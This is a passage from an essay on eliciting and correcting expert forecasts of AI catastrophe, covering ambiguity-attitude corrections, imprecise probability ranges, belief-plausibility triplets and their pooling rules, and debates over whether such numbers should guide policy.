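The practice stage can catch confusion about the task, which is common. Schlag and Tremewan (2020) found that a complicated payment method led some people to state a belief of 50% by mistake. Danz and colleagues found error rates above 40% among participants who saw full details of the incentives. The organisers should therefore use simple choices between two bets, tell members that honest choices serve them best, and give full details of the incentives only to those who ask.

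One near-term bet could be on whether Anthropic, OpenAI or another company will lead a named ranking of AI models on a given date. The other could be on the size of the year's largest loss from a cyberattack carried out by AI, divided into three ranges. The top range should be unlikely, because attitudes to moderate chances may not apply to rare events. Seven choices, each halving the remaining range of probabilities, can locate a matching probability to within one percentage point, so the 16 answers need 112 choices. Members shouldn't bet on their own employers, since they have other stakes in the result.

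In the third stage, the organisers should divide catastrophe into parts that can't overlap, such as deliberate misuse, loss of control and any other cause, with a rule for mixed cases. Each member then answers six questions on separate screens and in random order:

- the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050
- the chance of no AI catastrophe by 2050
- the chance of each of the three parts
- the chance of "a catastrophe from misuse, loss of control or any other cause", as one event.

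The last question describes the same event as the first, but in more detail. If naming the causes raises the answer, support theory can explain the increase but insensitivity can't. The scale should run from one in a million to 999,999 in a million, so that it includes tiny chances without suggesting that the right answer is tiny.

Suppose a member's bets give *a* = 0.10 for insensitivity and *b* = 0.04 for aversion, so that σ = 0.90 and τ = 0.03. If both attitudes also affect the member's unpaid long-run answers, the probabilities given for catastrophe and its complement should sum to 96%, and those given for the three parts should sum to 2τ, or six points, more than the probability given for their union. If insensitivity affects the unpaid answers but aversion affects only bets, τ in those answers is 0.05, so the first sum should be 100% and the excess should be ten points. The organisers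 can write down both predictions before they see any answers about catastrophe.

The member might then answer as follows:

| Event | Answer | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5% | 2.2% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 2.2% |
| Any other cause | 4% | 1.1% |
| Any of the three | 8% | 5.6% |
| No catastrophe | 88% | 94.4% |

Real answers won't fit the first prediction exactly, as these do, so the organisers should use the repeated answers to judge how large a mismatch random error could cause. They should publish the original and corrected figures side by side, with a range for each correction. For instance, if τ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04 and σ is 0.90, the corrected 5.6% could range from 4.4% to 6.7%. They should also report how many members failed each check, and keep those members in the uncorrected results.

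A panel of thirty people is large enough to test the procedure but too small to settle whether the near-term indexes correlate with the inconsistencies about catastrophe. The correlation in the sample would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and a panel of this size would reliably detect only true correlations of about 0.5 or more.

### Do attitudes carry over to catastrophe?

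The correction assumes that experts react to ambiguity about catastrophe as they do to ambiguity about next year's AI news, but there is evidence against this. *Testing Source Influence on Ambiguity Reaction* (Lotito, Maffioletti and Santoni, 2023) measured both indexes in 133 students in Rome. Each student bet on an Ellsberg urn and on either Covid-19, government bond yields or football, in both Italy and France. Students were generally more averse to ambiguity about the urn than about the real events, but less sensitive to likelihood for the real events. On the French questions, students who bet on Covid-19 were less sensitive to likelihood than those who bet on football.

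Covid-19 and football differ in how much people know and how strongly they feel about them, as do an AI catastrophe and a ranking of AI models. Von Gaudecker and colleagues also found that insensitivity carried over only partly from shares to the weather, and Henkel found that it was greater for weather further in the future. An expert is therefore probably more insensitive about a catastrophe by 2050 than about events next year, so a correction based on next year's events would probably be too small.

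The organisers could test this by adding bets on AI events one month away and comparing them with those a year away. If insensitivity rises with the delay, they should treat the near-term index as a minimum. They can also use the answers about catastrophe as a check. If a member with a measured τ of 0.03 puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, the corrected figure is below zero, so the attitude can't have carried over in that form, and the organisers should leave the 0.5% as it is.

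## Should experts give a range instead of one number?

A reader can't tell from a probability, even a perfectly corrected one, how much evidence the expert had. Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and have never seen a second coin tossed. You would probably give heads a 50% chance for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a similar pair of coins to distinguish the balance of evidence from its weight. The balance is even for both coins, but the weight is much greater for the one you have watched. Similarly, an expert who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance could have a lot of evidence or almost none.

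Defenders of single probabilities reply that the weight of evidence behind a number is reflected in how much new information would change it. Suppose two experts both say 10.05%. One is sure of that figure, while the other gives equal weight to 0.1% and 20%. Researchers then make a discovery that is three times as likely if 20% is right as if 0.1% is. The sure expert stays at 10.05%, but the unsure one moves to about 15%. Readers couldn't have predicted this difference from the published 10.05% alone, so they would still need to ask the experts for more information.

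### Two ways to describe doubt

An expert who is unsure of a probability can give a second-order distribution, which assigns a weight to each probability that might be right. The expert can also give an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities without weights, often expressed as a range.

Peter Walley developed the theory of imprecise probabilities in a 1991 book. Earlier theorists had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Walley built on the work of C.A.B. Smith, who had questioned this assumption. Without it, an expert with a belief interval from 0.1% to 20% can refuse both to buy and to sell a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs, at any price between 10 cents and $20.

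If an expert's range runs from 0.1% to 20%, the average is 10.05% when both ends get equal weight, but about 1.1% when the low end gets 95% of the weight. A range alone leaves out this useful information. However, an expert with little evidence may have no good reason to give one end a weight of 95% instead of 80%, and the ends of the range can be just as hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer to this difficulty is to use a more complicated description of belief only when the problem needs it.

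An expert's range can widen as the expert learns more, so its width is not a reliable measure of ignorance. If the range is 0.1% to 20% and a discovery triples the odds of catastrophe, the new range is 0.3% to 43%, more than twice as wide. Strong but conflicting evidence can also produce a wide range.

A range from 0% to 100% has the opposite problem, because ordinary evidence can't narrow it. The expert updates every probability in the range, but some are so close to 0% or 100% that they hardly move. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that someone who starts with a slightly narrower range can learn.

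### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) recommends asking experts for a probability and also asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, in which "belief" and "plausibility" are technical terms.

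Lohn explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. How likely are you to roll a star?

- You know that one face in six has a star, so your *belief* in a star is 1/6.
- All three hidden faces might have stars, which would make four, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- One in three of the faces you have seen has a star, so you might estimate its *probability* as 1/3.

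For AI, Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that none will, and I is ignorance. The three numbers sum to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as

*p* = C/(C + N).

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two very different triplets give a 25% probability of catastrophe:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
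|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing and gets 25% by comparing two very small amounts of evidence. Lohn points out that these mean different things for a policymaker, although both experts would say "25%".

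The last column of the table is not from Lohn. It shows what an expert would say if they divided their ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The answer is then

C + I/2 = I/2 + (1 − I)*p*,

which is the straight line for insensitivity without aversion, with τ = I/2 and σ = 1 − I. The range from belief to plausibility is also the belief interval in the model that Henkel described, with I in place of ε. Lohn's questions could therefore help test the mechanisms in earlier sections. If an expert gives 0.001 for C and 0.003 for N, a stated probability near 25% would suggest that they set their ignorance aside, and one near 50% that they split it. Lohn had not yet seen anyone apply belief and plausibility to AI risk.

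Triplets might also show what experts disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics began at about 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe, if the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about the case against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts this happened, because the concerned experts cited cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, which suggests a higher C, while the sceptics said that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which suggests a higher N.

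### Combining the triplets

Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to safety. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, an analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Agreement on catastrophe gets a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and agreement on safety gets 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the weight on conflict between the experts.

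Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same evidence and judged it differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows Lohn's results:

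| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 85% and 80% are ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| They are certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| They are certainty of safety, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| They are certainty of safety, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
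| They are certainty of safety, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The differences grow with the number of experts. Suppose ten experts each give catastrophe a 20% chance. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 89% if they treat the other 80% as ignorance, but about one in a million if they assign it to safety. The second figure is so small because the rule, like extremising, treats every answer below one half as fresh evidence against catastrophe. AI experts mostly read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so logarithmic pooling is usually the safer choice. It would leave ten identical opinions unchanged.

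Lohn admits that no rule suits every case and that some results are paradoxical. For example, suppose one investigator of an AI accident is 99% certain of sabotage and 1% certain of a software fault, while another is 99% certain of operator error and 1% certain of a software fault. Dempster's rule assigns complete certainty to a software fault, because it is the only cause that neither investigator ruled out.

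Lohn calls both probabilities and triplets "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and says experts may be worse at giving triplets because they have had less practice. The main argument for triplets is that they communicate risk better, and Lohn doesn't claim they are more accurate. The theory also has limits, and Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives examples of common kinds of uncertainty that belief functions are not general enough to represent.

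### Can we trust the ends of a range?

Asking for a range presumes that the expert's beliefs are imprecise. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked 43 scientists for probability intervals for events such as a major change in the Greenland ice sheet. A scientist with a single probability in mind might still give an interval because the question seems to call for one. Millner and colleagues instead used bets to test whether climate scientists' choices fitted a single set of probabilities, and most did.

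A form can reduce this problem by letting experts enter the same number twice. For events that will resolve soon, researchers can also use Schmidt's mixing bets to check whether an expert acts on the range they state.

Whoever asks for a range must also explain what its ends mean. An expert who gives 95% weight to a probability of 0.1% and 5% weight to 20% should answer "0.1% to 20%" if asked for every probability they consider possible. If asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right probability, they could answer 0.1% for both ends.

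Likelihood insensitivity can distort both ends of an expert's range. With τ = 0.03 and σ = 0.90, a range from 0.1% to 20% becomes 3.1% to 21%, so the top falls from 200 times the bottom to about seven times. Testing for additivity can reveal this distortion. The lowest probability of catastrophe and the highest probability of no catastrophe should sum to 100%, but this expert would give 3.1% and 92.9%, which sum to 96%.

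Rewarding honest ranges is harder than rewarding honest probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no ordinary numerical score can always make the forecaster's true range the single best report. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) traces the difficulty to the forecaster not knowing how the decision-maker will use the range. But telling the forecaster exactly how the range will be used invites manipulation. For instance, if the decision-maker will use only the midpoint, "0.1% to 20%" and "10% to 10.1%" are equally good reports.

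Singh and colleagues propose choosing the method at random and telling the forecaster only the chance of each one. A forecaster who knows that the decision-maker might use either end of the range has a reason to get both right. The score still depends on the outcome, so it can't reward anyone for giving an honest range for the probability of extinction.

### Must a rational person have one probability?

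The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities for an event. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact number seems right for the chance that the next object will be toothpaste, so a range such as 10% to 80% is a natural answer.

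Now suppose someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. Bet A is attractive only if the chance of toothpaste is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. Your range extends past both thresholds, so it seems you could reasonably refuse A and then B. Elga says no rational person would turn down a sure $5 in this way.

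You could avoid the problem by always betting as if the probability were the midpoint of your range, here 45%. You would then value a ticket that pays $100 on toothpaste at exactly $45. Elga objects that if your evidence is too poor to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45.

Two years later, Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the maxmin rule escapes the argument. A maxmin bettor who thinks ahead can see that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B, because its worst expected result is a loss of $7.50, and they will end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because adding it turns a worst expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. They therefore take both bets.

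Maxmin is also awkward because it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Other philosophers defend ranges without relying on maxmin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule can be reasonable even if it permits someone to refuse both bets.

The outcome of this argument matters little for surveys of AI experts. Elga allows that rational people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities, as long as each person has just one. A policymaker could therefore agree with Elga and still want to know which probabilities the evidence allows.

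### Whose caution should count?

Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. The philosopher James Joyce argues that the difference in evidence behind the two coins is worth representing, and on that view it seems reasonable to prefer a bet on the coin you have watched. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices come from misapplying a rule of thumb. It makes sense to be suspicious of unknown odds in everyday life, where someone who offers you a bet may well know more than you do, but they consider it a mistake to apply the same rule to an urn that nobody has rigged. Schmidt holds that there is no rational benchmark for decisions under ambiguity.

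Ambiguity aversion doesn't belong in an expert's probability. If it is a mistake, nobody should base policy on it, and if it is reasonable, the decision-maker should choose how cautious to be. Otherwise, an expert whose interval runs from 0.1% to 20% might report 20% to be safe. An official might then double that to be safe, arriving at 40%, which is twice the highest probability the expert thought possible.

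The expert also can't know which number would be cautious, because that depends on who uses it. The cautious number is 20% for a government deciding whether to buy protection that is certain to work, but 0.1% for an investor deciding whether to bet that a catastrophe will happen.

Some adjustments for ignorance reflect what the expert actually believes. Suppose an expert's model gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, but the expert sees a 5% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%. Averaging the two cases by their likelihood gives an overall probability of 0.51%, about 50 times the model's figure. An analyst who changed this back to 0.01% to correct for ambiguity aversion would be discarding the expert's doubt about the model.

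A range lets the decision-maker choose how cautious to be, but it can also support almost any policy. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a government could certainly prevent it. With a range from 0.1% to 20%, prevention is worth between $1 billion and $200 billion. That justifies measures that cost less than $1 billion and rules out those that cost more than $200 billion, but people can defend either choice for anything in between. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the range open to dispute runs from $1 billion to $997 billion. Lohn expects high plausibility figures to encourage more aggressive policies, but opponents of those policies could just as easily quote the low belief.

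Experts should give both a best estimate and a range. They should also explain the evidence behind each, so that an official who relies on one end of the range has to say why.

### Should such numbers guide policy at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to a range as well as a single number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government needs to justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons it can explain, and that nobody can give such reasons for these probabilities. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so they are guessing.

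A good record on other questions doesn't solve this, they argue, because it can't reveal a habit of overstating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event: F, who always reports it, and G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. To be 95% sure that F would get the better score, an organiser would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and around a trillion under the quadratic rule.

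This result matters here because G's habit resembles the floor τ in the linear model of insensitivity, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Only 1% of the events in the example are rare enough for F and G to give different answers. If both forecast the same thousand independent events, each with a true chance of 0.1%, F would get the better logarithmic score about 98% of the time. Organisers can therefore detect the habit by testing forecasters on rare events. Their other objection still holds, since a forecaster who predicts rare earthquakes well may have no special insight into AI.

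Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to ignore the risk. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of the essay asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader also asked whether policies should work well if the risk is high.

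The essay places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so it gives little attention to reasons why forecasts might be too low. That is a defensible political principle, but the probability still matters. A government that refuses to spend $10 billion on a sure way to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe is acting as if the chance is below 1%, whether or not it states a number.

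In September 2026, Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* repeated the argument, quoting Narayanan and Kapoor in response to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and added that combining experts' numbers only turns many baseless numbers into one. Averaging can hide how little evidence the experts have, but a hunch from someone who has studied the subject may still contain some information. Readers could better judge how much if experts were asked for the evidence on each side.
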